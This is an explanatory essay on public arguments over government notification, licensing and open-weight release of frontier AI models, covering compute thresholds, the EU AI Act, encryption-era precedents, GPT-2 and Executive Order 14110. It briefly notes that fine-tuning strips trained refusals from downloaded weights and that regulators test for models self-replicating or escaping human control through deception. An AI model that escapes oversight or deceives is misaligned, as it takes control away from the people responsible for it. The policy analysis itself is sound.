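# Government oversight of frontier AI training and release: the public arguments for and against

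## What training, release and oversight mean

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Since 2023, AI policy has been divided over whether a developer should have to tell a government when it is training one, and whether anyone should publish a finished one for the world to download. Both questions depend on how a model is made and what exactly a developer gives away by releasing it. They also depend on the distinction between two kinds of legal power, which public debate often blurs.

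### What happens in a training run

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and calculates what is likely to come next. The numbers that determine its behaviour are called *weights*, or parameters. At the start they are random and the output is gibberish. A *training run* is the computation, lasting weeks or months, that sets the weights from data. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then predicts the next token in a passage, and the software compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The run repeats this over trillions of tokens.

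Meta, the owner of Facebook, described one such run in unusual detail in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Its largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens with up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors. This first stage, pre-training, produces a model whose weights encode a great deal of knowledge but which does not follow instructions. A second stage, post-training, uses example answers and human preferences to adjust the same weights until the model behaves like an assistant. Meta also built in safety measures at this stage. A model's refusals of dangerous requests therefore come largely from a late adjustment to weights that already encode the knowledge, and anyone who has the weights can adjust them again.

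Developers plan runs of this size, so they know roughly how big a run will be before it begins. A duty to report that figure in advance would cover information they already have. Meta, for example, first trained a series of small models and extrapolated from them to the best size for its budget. The extrapolation suggested 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, close to what Meta then built. A model's abilities are harder to predict. Meta forecast its model's score on one set of science questions fairly well, but warned that such extrapolations can be noisy and usually predict only the error in guessing the next token.

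### Counting the computation

A law about frontier models has to identify them somehow, and lawmakers have mostly settled on *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, the European Commission (2025) gives a standard approximation for large language models of the ordinary kind:

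C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six has a simple origin. For each token, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition as the text passes forward through the model, and in about four more operations on the way back, when the software works out the corrections. For Llama 3.1 405B this gives

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

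which matches the figure Meta reports. A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The European threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and Llama 3.1 405B lies almost four times above it. The American threshold of 10^26, which President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced, is more than twice as high as the model's total. The same model thus falls inside one regime and outside the other. (Llama 3.1 405B dates from July 2024 and is useful only for the arithmetic, because Meta published the numbers.)

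The Commission also accepts a second method, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. If the total number of operations is known, the same formula gives the length of a run. Meta reports about 400 trillion operations per second from each of 16,384 chips in the main configuration, so 3.8 × 10^25 operations would take about 67 days. A government could therefore learn of such a run during the roughly two months it is under way.

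Counting training computation is more complicated than the formula suggests. In a "mixture-of-experts" model, each token passes through only some of the weights, so P covers only those active weights. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's account of its own models, uses this version as a cross-check and puts the developer's largest model at about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a twentieth of the European threshold. The total also depends on what is included. The European Commission counts the computation used to generate private synthetic training data, including samples the developer discards, but leaves out safety tests and failed experiments. It also leaves out the training of a parent model in *distillation*, where a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, so a distilled model's total can omit much of the computation behind its abilities. Estimates may be off by 30 percent.

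People disagree about whether thresholds of this sort catch the right models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes training compute as "only a very imperfect proxy for risk", though one that is relatively easy to measure.

### Degrees of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access to AI models, from fully closed to fully open, although people usually speak only of open and closed ones. The existence of a fully closed model may be unknown outside a small group in the company. In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step. With hosted access, people use a website to type to a model that runs on the developer's machines. Access through an application programming interface (API) lets other companies' software send requests to the model, usually for a fee. The fifth level is downloadable models, and the sixth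 is fully open models, for which the developer also publishes the training data, code and documentation.

*Internal use* means that a developer runs a model inside the company, before or without any public release. A model in internal use can already write software or do research. Under European law, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, internal use counts as placing the model on the market when it is essential to a product or service for others, or when it affects the rights of people in the European Union.

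The important distinction in the dispute over release is between models offered through an API and models whose weights can be downloaded. A *closed model* is one that outsiders can reach only through its developer's service or a host the developer has licensed. An *open-weight release* publishes the weights for download, with or without the training data and code. "Open source" is a stricter term, but companies use it loosely. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness*, point out that Meta calls its Llama models open source while withholding the training data and requiring a special licence from companies with more than 700 million monthly users. The European Commission lists limits of that type among the terms that disqualify a licence as free and open-source. Whatever the licence says, anyone who has downloaded the weights has a working model, and the developer cannot take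 it back.

### Why a service can be withdrawn and a download cannot

When a model runs as a service, the weights stay on machines that the developer or its licensed host controls, and every request goes to those machines. The service also includes filters that screen requests and answers, hidden instructions that set the model's manner, and logs of who asked what. If something goes wrong, the developer can tighten a filter, close an account or switch the model off, and the change takes effect from the next request.

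Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run the model without filters or monitoring. They can also *fine-tune* it, which means training it a little further on chosen examples, and this is enough to remove trained refusals. Llama 3.1 405B, at two bytes per weight, is a file of about 810 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive. The developer can take the file off its website and ask others to do the same, which stops some future downloads. But *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes that nobody can revoke the copies already made, and people can pass those on from one computer to another. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that determined attackers could retrain the company's own open-weight models for harm, and that OpenAI would have no way to add protections or revoke access.

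Partial restrictions on release have a poor record. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only as a hosted service, but the weights leaked twelve days later, according to Solaiman. Closed models share this weakness, because a developer can withdraw one only as long as nobody has stolen its weights.

Two things soften the contrast somewhat. First, a large model is cheap to copy but expensive to run. Because 810 gigabytes is more than the memory of ten H100 processors, many people who use a big open-weight model will rent it from a hosting company, and Kapoor and colleagues observe that developers may be able to arrange some monitoring with such hosts. This does little about a well-funded attacker with its own machines. Second, many users want permanence. A hospital or laboratory that holds the weights need not send its data to anyone, and it keeps its tool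 when a company retires a product or changes which answers it allows.

### The measures, from weakest to strongest

Governments have a range of measures to choose from. The table puts them in rough order of strength.

| Measure | What it requires | Can the government stop the model with it? |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | The developer publishes how it assesses and limits dangers | No |
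| Notification | The developer tells a government that it is training, or has trained, a model above a threshold | No |
| Continuing reports | The developer keeps the government informed of test results, security and incidents | No |
| Pre-release testing | The developer or an outside body examines the model for dangerous capabilities before the public gets it | Not by itself, though a launch may have to wait for the results |
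| Power to halt | The developer must stop training or withdraw a model if the government orders it | Yes, once the government acts |
| Licensing | The developer needs a permit before it trains or releases | Yes, simply by not granting one |
| Prohibition | Nobody may train, or nobody may publish, a model of the kind in question | Yes, in every case |

The measures in the first four rows give a government or the public information, while those from the fifth row down let a government prevent something. A *notification duty* in the strict sense requires a developer to report but gives the recipient no power to withhold permission. Much argument about AI regulation goes wrong because one side attacks a reporting rule as if it were a licence, or the other side defends it as if a report alone could keep a dangerous model off the market.

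The EU AI Act separates the duty to notify from the power to intervene. A developer whose model reaches 10^25 FLOP, or who learns that it will, must notify the European Commission within two weeks but does not have to wait for permission. The developer may argue in the notification that the model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the developer takes on further duties (evaluation, risk assessment, incident reports and cybersecurity), but the rejection does not ban training or release. Other articles allow the Commission to request information, evaluate a model itself, demand changes or a recall from the market, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Someone could consistently support the notification article and oppose the recall article.

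Still, people who equate reporting duties with stronger controls have some reason to. A government cannot halt a training run it doesn't know about, so stronger controls depend on notification, and opponents can reasonably fear that one will lead to the other. A government that knows about a model can also pressure its developer without any statute. But these are predictions about what officials will do with information, and they need evidence beyond the wording of a reporting duty.

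The order of the table also depends on how a developer plans to release its model. A recall order can shut down a closed service within hours, but it can't retrieve open weights that people have already downloaded. Nobel and colleagues argue that some proposed licensing and certification schemes would in practice prohibit open release, because they require continuing control over the model, which a developer gives up by publishing the weights. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, took the prospect of an outright ban on open weights seriously enough to urge policymakers against it in a July 2026 letter, as CBS News reported in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

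### Two questions and two framings

Should the developer of a frontier model have to notify a government of the training run, and should a developer be free to publish the weights of such a model? These questions can be answered independently. The European Union requires notification above its threshold for both open and closed models and does not forbid open release. A different policy could leave training unregulated and restrict only publication, on the ground that publication cannot be undone. A model that never leaves its developer's own machines raises only the question about training.

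Two general attitudes underlie the particular answers, and they differ over who decides and who has to prove what. On the *libertarian framing*, developers are free by default to train and publish models, users decide what to do with them, and anyone who wants to restrict either group must prove the need. On the *statist framing*, the state should supervise capabilities that significantly affect the public. A public authority has the final say, and the developer must show that the model is safe.

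The evidence is often too thin to prove either that a model is dangerous or that it is safe, so two people who agree on every fact about it can reach opposite conclusions because they place the burden of proof differently. Kapoor and colleagues concluded in 2024 that, for most kinds of misuse, research could not yet establish how much open models add to the dangers of existing technology. If those who want to restrict a model must prove the need, a finding like that means the weights can be released. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". If Krueger is right and the developer must prove safety, no frontier model would pass.

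The two framings are the ends of a scale, not party labels. Most positions fall between them, and one person may be closer to one end on training and closer to the other on releasing weights. The European rule falls in the middle. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has capabilities on a par with the most advanced models, and the developer has to argue otherwise. Below that threshold, the Commission has to make the case for supervision.

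## Before 2023: encryption, GPT-2 and whether publishing is speech

Both sides of the AI dispute cite an earlier fight over encryption software, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the late 1990s, American law treated strong encryption as a weapon, and the State Department listed it among munitions. Americans could use any encryption at home but needed a licence to send a strong program abroad. The intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages, and the police feared wiretaps would stop being useful. In 1997 FBI director Louis Freeh told the Senate that unbreakable encryption would devastate the fight against crime and terrorism.

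### Encryption and the courts

Encryption software got past the export controls from the start. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, gave away Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that let ordinary people encrypt their email, and copies soon reached other countries. The federal government investigated him for about three years and closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, because the export rules did not cover printed material. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and turned it back into working software.

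Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption algorithm called Snuffle while he was a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley. The State Department refused him permission to publish either the program or the paper describing it, so he sued. He won in the trial court and again, in 1999, before a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Judge Fletcher found that the rules required scientists to get a licence before publishing, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate procedural safeguards. The panel protected source code, the text that programmers write and read, as speech because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to each other. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) notes that the panel did not decide whether object code, the ones and zeros that a machine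 runs, is also protected.

The ruling was weaker than its reputation suggests. The panel split two to one, and Internet Library reports that Judge Bright, who supplied the second vote, saw merit in the dissent. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before more judges and withdrew the opinion, so it is not binding precedent. The government changed the rules before the rehearing could take place. Accounts of the ending differ. Rozenshtein describes a settlement that let Bernstein post his work, while IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice* says he returned to court in 2002, arguing that the revised rules still restrained speech. A judge dismissed that suit in 2003, after the government said it did not mean to enforce the rules against him.

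*Junger v. Daley* (2000) set a firmer precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment, the free-speech guarantee in the American constitution, protects source code. But it added that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it, and it sent the case back without striking down the controls. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit accepted that a program for decrypting DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it. The slogan people took from these cases, "code is speech", is true of some code but doesn't settle whether a government may restrict it.

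The controls ended partly because of the courts, but also because American software companies were losing foreign customers and online commerce needed strong encryption. The rule of January 2000 freed publicly available source code from licensing, but the publisher still had to send the government the web address or a copy. This notification duty lasted for most published encryption code until 2021. Here reporting remained after most of the control had gone, whereas opponents of such duties fear that reporting will lead to control.

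### GPT-2 and staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. The company published a paper and a much smaller version but withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. It worried that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others, flood social media with abuse and automate spam. No government had asked OpenAI to withhold anything. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, and watched for misuse between releases.

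Many researchers were scornful. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who then directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and making its results impossible to reproduce. Hugh Zhang, then at Stanford, compared GPT-2 with Photoshop in an open letter in *The Gradient*, an online magazine about AI. He argued that people had learned to distrust photographs because everyone knew Photoshop existed, and that releasing GPT-2 widely would teach them to distrust text. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, made the most practical objection by publishing their own replica. They estimated the computing cost at about $50,000.

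When OpenAI published the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. It also reported that readers in a Cornell survey gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, and that researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the model's output, which the company considered too low a rate to rely on alone.

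Critics concluded that the alarm had been false and had delayed researchers by nine months. OpenAI and its defenders concluded that a small precaution had given them time to study the model, and that developers should practise before a release that mattered more. The critics look right about GPT-2 itself. OpenAI's caution can't explain the lack of apparent harm after August, because by then anyone who wanted a model of that size could download the replica. But nine months without apparent harm from a weak model is poor evidence about stronger ones such as Llama 3.1 405B, which has 270 times as many weights.

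### Are weights expression or a device?

Whether the First Amendment protects model weights was still an open question in late 2026. Rozenshtein thinks it generally does not. He argues that anyone with basic Python can follow the source code of a toy model, but even an expert cannot interpret its weights, which are a list of numbers, without running the model or analysing it by computer. He classes weights with object code, as instructions to a machine. He also argues that weights are not speech merely because they convey information about themselves, since by that standard everything would be speech. He borrows two examples from the law professor Orin Kerr's reply to *Junger*: the best way to explain how a padlock works is to hand someone the padlock, and robbing a bank is a very instructive way to teach bank robbery.

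He allows some exceptions. A ban might violate the rights of users who need the weights to run a model, just as the government could not ban the sale of a video game. But most people use models through a hosted service, so he expects this exception to matter little. Someone might also publish weights as a protest, and a court would then have to assess the restriction.

Paradis (2024) argues in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* that weights, unlike algorithms, are data rather than instructions, and that a language model's weights encode a body of human speech that people chose and arranged. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court said that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is itself expressive. Paradis doesn't think it matters that people can't read the weights, since they can't read the pits on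 a CD either. He would apply *strict scrutiny*, which requires the government to show that a law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly drawn.

The CD comparison seems to me the weak point in that argument only if one asks what comes out.

In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Rozenshtein and two other law professors argue that nobody chooses the sentences a language model produces, unlike the recording on a CD. ChatGPT, for example, can name a favourite Beatle whom nobody at OpenAI prefers. The professors regard models as tools for expression, which get weaker protection than speech. They expect courts to apply *intermediate scrutiny*, under which a safety rule survives if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and burdens speech no more than that interest requires. Salib (2024) also argues that a model's answers are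 not the speech of any protected person, while TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that they are.

The closest recent ruling concerns files for 3D-printed guns. In February 2026, Judge Krause (2026) wrote for the Third Circuit in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* that the First Amendment covers some code, but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use", as quoted by Bearing Arms (2026), a gun-rights site. The plaintiffs lost because their complaint did not show what anyone expressed with the files. They have since petitioned the Supreme Court, and Defense Distributed (2026) claims that the appeals courts now disagree about when code counts as speech. A developer of open weights could probably plead more than the gun company did, because researchers study weights and publish altered versions of them. It would still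 be disputed whether that makes the weights themselves expressive or only the research.

### What a licence to publish would need

A rule that forbids publication until an official permits it is a *prior restraint*. American courts distrust such rules more than punishment after the fact, because a censor can suppress a work by not answering. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that the censor must act by a short, fixed deadline and bear the burden of proof, and that a judge must decide promptly. Other cases require the licensing criteria to be narrow and definite. A licensing rule for model weights that followed these cases might give an agency thirty days to test a model for a few listed capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, and require it to persuade a judge if it wanted to stop the release.

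Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing regime should contain First Amendment protections even though nobody knows whether weights are speech. He is worried about export controls, which the government can already use. According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department can impose an export licence requirement on a company by letter, with immediate effect and no public consultation, and in June 2026 it used export controls for the first time to restrict access to an AI model. Vagle, quoted in Dog Shirt Daily's *A Great Molasses Flood Update*, sees a risk in either outcome if the government defends such controls in court. If it lost, it could not regulate the release of weights at all in the near term, and if it won, officials could restrict models with few checks.

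Rozenshtein rejects the presumption that weights are speech, though someone who shares his reading of the law could still want Vagle's safeguards as good policy. However, a thirty-day deadline may suit a judge and be too short for serious testing. An agency can correct a wrongful delay, but nobody can recall a model that was released because the agency missed its deadline. Yet without a deadline, an agency has little reason ever to approve a release.

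### Is a duty to report compelled speech?

A notification duty does not stop anyone from publishing, so the objection to it is that the First Amendment also limits the government's power to compel speech. Courts are fairly tolerant of requirements to disclose facts. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let a state require factual, uncontroversial statements in advertising, provided the requirement was reasonable and not unduly burdensome. A business has little free-speech interest in withholding a plain fact from its customers, and disclosure informs people without silencing anyone. *Zauderer* does not fit exactly, because a confidential report of a training run is not advertising, but companies routinely file factual returns on tax and pollution.

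Requirements to disclose opinions are easier to challenge than requirements to disclose facts. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California rule that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation, because it forced them to take positions on contested matters. A duty to report a run's training compute looks safe by comparison, but assessing how a model might cause a catastrophe requires judgement, so a developer has more grounds to object to publishing such an assessment. Requirements to publish safety plans, the mildest measure in practice, may therefore be more open to legal challenge than notification requirements.

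Paradis would go further and apply strict scrutiny to laws that target the size of language models, which a compute threshold does. His argument is hard to extend to a law that only requires a report, because the threshold is the same regardless of the training text's content and the developer may train and publish as before. Bet On It's *LLMs and SCOTUS* claims that nearly all AI regulation is unlawful because AI output is speech, but predicts that the Supreme Court will side with the government. A reader there replies, more persuasively, that rules on safety testing or training data regulate conduct, even when that conduct produces words.

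### How far the encryption analogy goes

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that represented Bernstein, argues that limits on AI models raise the same speech concerns as the old limits on encryption. The comparison works well for enforcement, because weights cross borders as easily as PGP did, and an American licence requirement binds foreign developers no more than it bound foreign cryptographers. Restricting a protective tool can also hurt the people it protects. Companies deliberately weakened the encryption in their products to satisfy the export rules, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still force many websites to use it. Restricting open models could similarly hurt defenders who use them to find flaws in their own software.

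One student wrote Snuffle, whereas only a few organisations can afford a frontier training run. A government can find those organisations, so a reporting duty is far easier to enforce than the encryption controls were. It is less clear how long a restriction on release would be effective. The GPT-2 replica took six months, and Nobel and colleagues cite an estimate that open models trail closed ones by about three months on average. They also note that the encryption controls applied to one narrow kind of code and never threatened open publication as such, a difference that favours the opponents of restriction.

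Encryption and AI models differ most in the harms they can cause. Encryption hides what people do, and the FBI complained about lost evidence, but a criminal still had to know how to commit the crime. A capable model might supply that knowledge. Encryption also favours the defender, because each extra bit in a key adds almost no work for the user but doubles the number of keys an attacker must try. A model that finds holes in software doesn't inherently favour the defender, and the advantage may go to whoever runs it first.

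## 2023 to January 2025: the first duty to report training runs

American encryption controls at first required a licence and later required only that a copy be sent to the government. The debate over frontier AI also moved from licensing to reporting, but much faster. In May 2023 the head of OpenAI asked the Senate to require licences. By the end of October the United States had introduced a duty to report instead. That duty ended in January 2025, less than fifteen months later, and no licensing requirement replaced it.

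### From a licence to a registry

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, less than six months after the launch of ChatGPT. He made three proposals, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing: a new agency to license the most capable systems and withdraw licences if necessary, tests that a model must pass before release, and independent audits. One test would check whether a model could copy itself onto outside machines. Altman said that licensing was meant for much more powerful future systems, and that the models of 2023 did not require a new agency.

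Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman how a law would define the systems it covered. Altman thought a compute threshold would be easiest, though it would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on capabilities, such as the ability to help create new biological agents, which would be harder to write but more accurate. Start-ups, researchers and open-source developers below the threshold would carry on as before. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, wanted rules for the uses of AI, where it affects people. Altman had the better reception. The law firm Pillsbury reported that some senators from both parties supported a federal agency.

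Two papers in July proposed first steps that a government could take. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, argued that frontier models are hard to regulate for three reasons. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is in use, and models spread quickly through theft, leaks and imitation. They wanted safety standards, reports to regulators and some means of enforcement. They discussed licences at length but thought them justified only for the riskiest activities, and warned that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers more than the danger warranted.

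*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, proposed a narrower measure. Each government would keep a register of models at or slightly above the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Developers would confidentially describe a model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the weights or the data. The draft EU AI Act, by contrast, would have put such details in a public database and attached further obligations.

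The registry went beyond a duty to notify, however. Hadfield and colleagues would have made it illegal to offer or use an unregistered model, and they listed removal from the register among the penalties for a deceptive report. A government could therefore take a model off the market, but only if the report was false or inadequate, so its power would depend largely on who decides what is adequate.

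### The case for telling the government

The argument for notification starts from the fact that a developer knows how large its next run is, what data goes into it and what its own tests have found, while officials know only what the company has chosen to publish. Even the company can only guess at what its competitors are doing. Hadfield and colleagues call this lack of information inconvenient and, in a democracy, illegitimate, because company executives answer to shareholders while the consequences fall on everyone.

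Voluntary disclosure might close some of the gap, but a company with something to hide can decline. The Carnegie proposal would use registration to separate companies willing to follow a simple rule from those that evade it. That works only if the government has another way to detect unregistered models, and computing facilities are the obvious place to look. In July 2023, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed that the government track data centres capable of producing frontier models and require checks on customers who use large amounts of computation (CNAS 2023).

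A second part of the argument is that notice of a training run gives officials weeks or months to prepare for a dangerous model. Suppose a model turns out to be very good at breaking into computer systems. Officials who first hear about it on launch day have to find experts, get access, run tests and warn hospitals and power companies while the public is already using it. Waiting until release may also be too late because, as Anderljung and colleagues point out, thieves can steal a model before its launch, and companies use models internally before releasing them.

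Officials who receive notice of a training run learn its date and which company to call, but not what the model will be able to do. To be useful for planning, a report has to include more than the number of operations. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) proposes that developers also disclose where their computing clusters are, how they protect them, and which teams will test the model, with what resources and for how many weeks. Knowing the length of testing would let a government see in advance if a company had left too little time for it.

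Finally, uncertainty is a respectable argument for starting with a light duty. In 2023 nobody knew which tests a licence should require, and a government that wrote the requirements anyway would probably have written bad ones. Reports cost little, and officials learn from reading them. The reports also provide evidence for deciding whether anything stricter is necessary.

### How Executive Order 14110 worked

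President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 required the Secretary of Commerce to introduce reporting duties within 90 days under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct and survey industry for national defence.

The duty applied to companies developing, or showing an intention to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) applies the term to general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating powerful cyberattacks; and escaping human control through deception. Models with safeguards were still covered,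 which makes sense given how easily fine-tuning removes safeguards.

A company can't readily tell in advance whether a model fits that description, so the order added numbers that would apply until the Commerce Department set its own:

| What the company has or is building | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| A general model | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training |
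| A computing cluster in one data centre | A theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, with fast internal networking |

The biological threshold is a thousand times lower because models of proteins and DNA are much smaller than chatbots and their subject is closer to the feared harm. A model exceeded it within months. In June 2024 EvolutionaryScale, a company founded by former Meta researchers, announced a protein model, ESM3, and said training it took about 10^24 operations, ten times the threshold.

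The cluster threshold was high. The 16,384 processors Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B have only about a sixth of the required peak speed. A cluster at the threshold, running at 40 percent of its peak, would perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days. A developer with a cluster the size of Meta's could still perform that many in roughly six months, and would then have to report the model itself.

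Companies had to tell the government about three things. The first was any current or planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. The second was who owned and possessed the model weights, and how they were secured. The third was the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do something dangerous, and what the company had done in response. Those tests included checks on whether a model could help with biological weapons, discover software flaws or replicate itself.

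Under a separate provision, American cloud companies were to report foreigners who rented their machines for a large training run, and to demand the same information from foreign resellers. The order based this provision on emergency economic powers rather than the Defense Production Act. Section 4.2 did not let the government halt a run or refuse permission for a release.

The Commerce Department first collected the information through a mandatory survey sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified. In September its Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, proposed a permanent system. Under the proposal in the Federal Register (2024), companies would report every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the following six months. A company that was no longer covered would have to file seven more quarterly reports confirming that nothing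 had changed. Companies would also have to answer the bureau's follow-up questions, according to a summary by the law firm Steptoe, *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

The six-month horizon was meant to give officials notice before training began. But a company could decide on a 67-day run like Meta's just after filing a quarterly report and finish it before the next one was due.

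### Notice and licence together: the senators' plan

In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran (Republicans), Jack Reed (Democrat) and Angus King (independent) proposed writing such duties into law. Their text, which the policy archive AGORA reprints as *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), keeps the order's 10^26 threshold and focuses on biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers. Sellers of large amounts of computing power would have to vet their customers and report big purchases. Developers would have to notify an oversight body before starting a training run and get a licence before releasing the model. Licences would be tiered, so a low-risk model could be open-weight while a riskier one could go only to vetted customers.

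The senators left open whether the overseer should be a new agency, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a committee of several agencies. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Jack Reed's office, stresses that the plan covered only models nobody had yet built. That December, the four and Senator Maggie Hassan introduced a bill to create a review office in the Commerce Department, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Hassan's office. The Congress ended two weeks later without voting on it.

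Under the senators' plan, developers need only give notice of training, because the model has not yet reached the public, but they need approval for release, which may be irreversible. Approval at release does not cover models that are dangerous in internal use or stolen before launch, so the senators added security requirements during development.

### Capture, secrecy and the road to permits

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, made the best-known objection in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023). He compared the push for AI regulation to Prohibition, which Baptists sincerely campaigned for and bootleggers profited from. In his view, people who fear AI are the Baptists, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want the government to protect them from start-ups and open-source competitors. As an example, he said the banking reforms after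 2008, which the public wanted as a check on the largest banks, left those banks larger.

There was reason for suspicion, because Altman was asking for a licence his own company could easily obtain. Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft helped to write *Frontier AI Regulation*, and Hadfield had advised OpenAI since 2018, according to her Carnegie biography. Anderljung and colleagues concede that regulation can strengthen incumbents and say that its designers should actively work against this. They also worry about another kind of capture, in which an agency without its own experts comes to rely on the companies it supervises.

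The objection is much stronger against a licence than against a report. At the speed Meta achieved with its processors, 10^26 operations take about 69 million processor-hours, which would cost roughly $140 million at an assumed rental price of two dollars an hour. A company that can pay this can also file a quarterly report. But a start-up that waits six months for a licence may lose its whole lead, while an incumbent can live on its existing products. Altman later changed his position. Fortune (2025) described his May 2025 Senate testimony as "worlds away" from his appearance two years before. He may have honestly changed his mind, or his company may have wanted a licence while it was far ahead and lost interest as others caught up.

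Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, opposed licensing on practical grounds in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (June 2023). They argued that the cost of building a model of a given ability keeps falling, so more and more people can build one, and a government that wanted to stop them all would need increasingly intrusive surveillance of computers. They also argued that licensing would leave society dependent on a few models, so a flaw in one would appear in thousands of products. Supporters of licensing can answer that delaying the first dangerous model is worthwhile even if others follow, because defenders can use the time. The faster costs fall, the less time defenders have. The argument about falling costs is weaker against a reporting duty, because a list of the leading developers is useful even if it misses everyone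 else.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, was concerned about the power that secrecy gives. *Frontier AI Regulation* thanks him for comments on a draft, but he evidently remained unconvinced. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (July 2023), he argued that strict licensing and surveillance would reserve full access to the most powerful models for a few companies and governments, leaving everyone else with only the limited versions those companies chose to sell. If AI becomes as powerful as the advocates of regulation expect, he reasoned, concentrating that power is dangerous, and distributing the technology widely is society's best defence.

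Most of this argument does not apply to a duty to report, which takes no model away from anyone, but one part does. The Carnegie registry was confidential, and so were the reports under the order. Confidential reports inform officials without informing the public. Someone who distrusts a close relationship between the state and a few large companies could find that worse than no reports. It would help to publish the existence and approximate size of each run, which reveal little, and keep the training methods and security arrangements confidential, since they reveal a lot.

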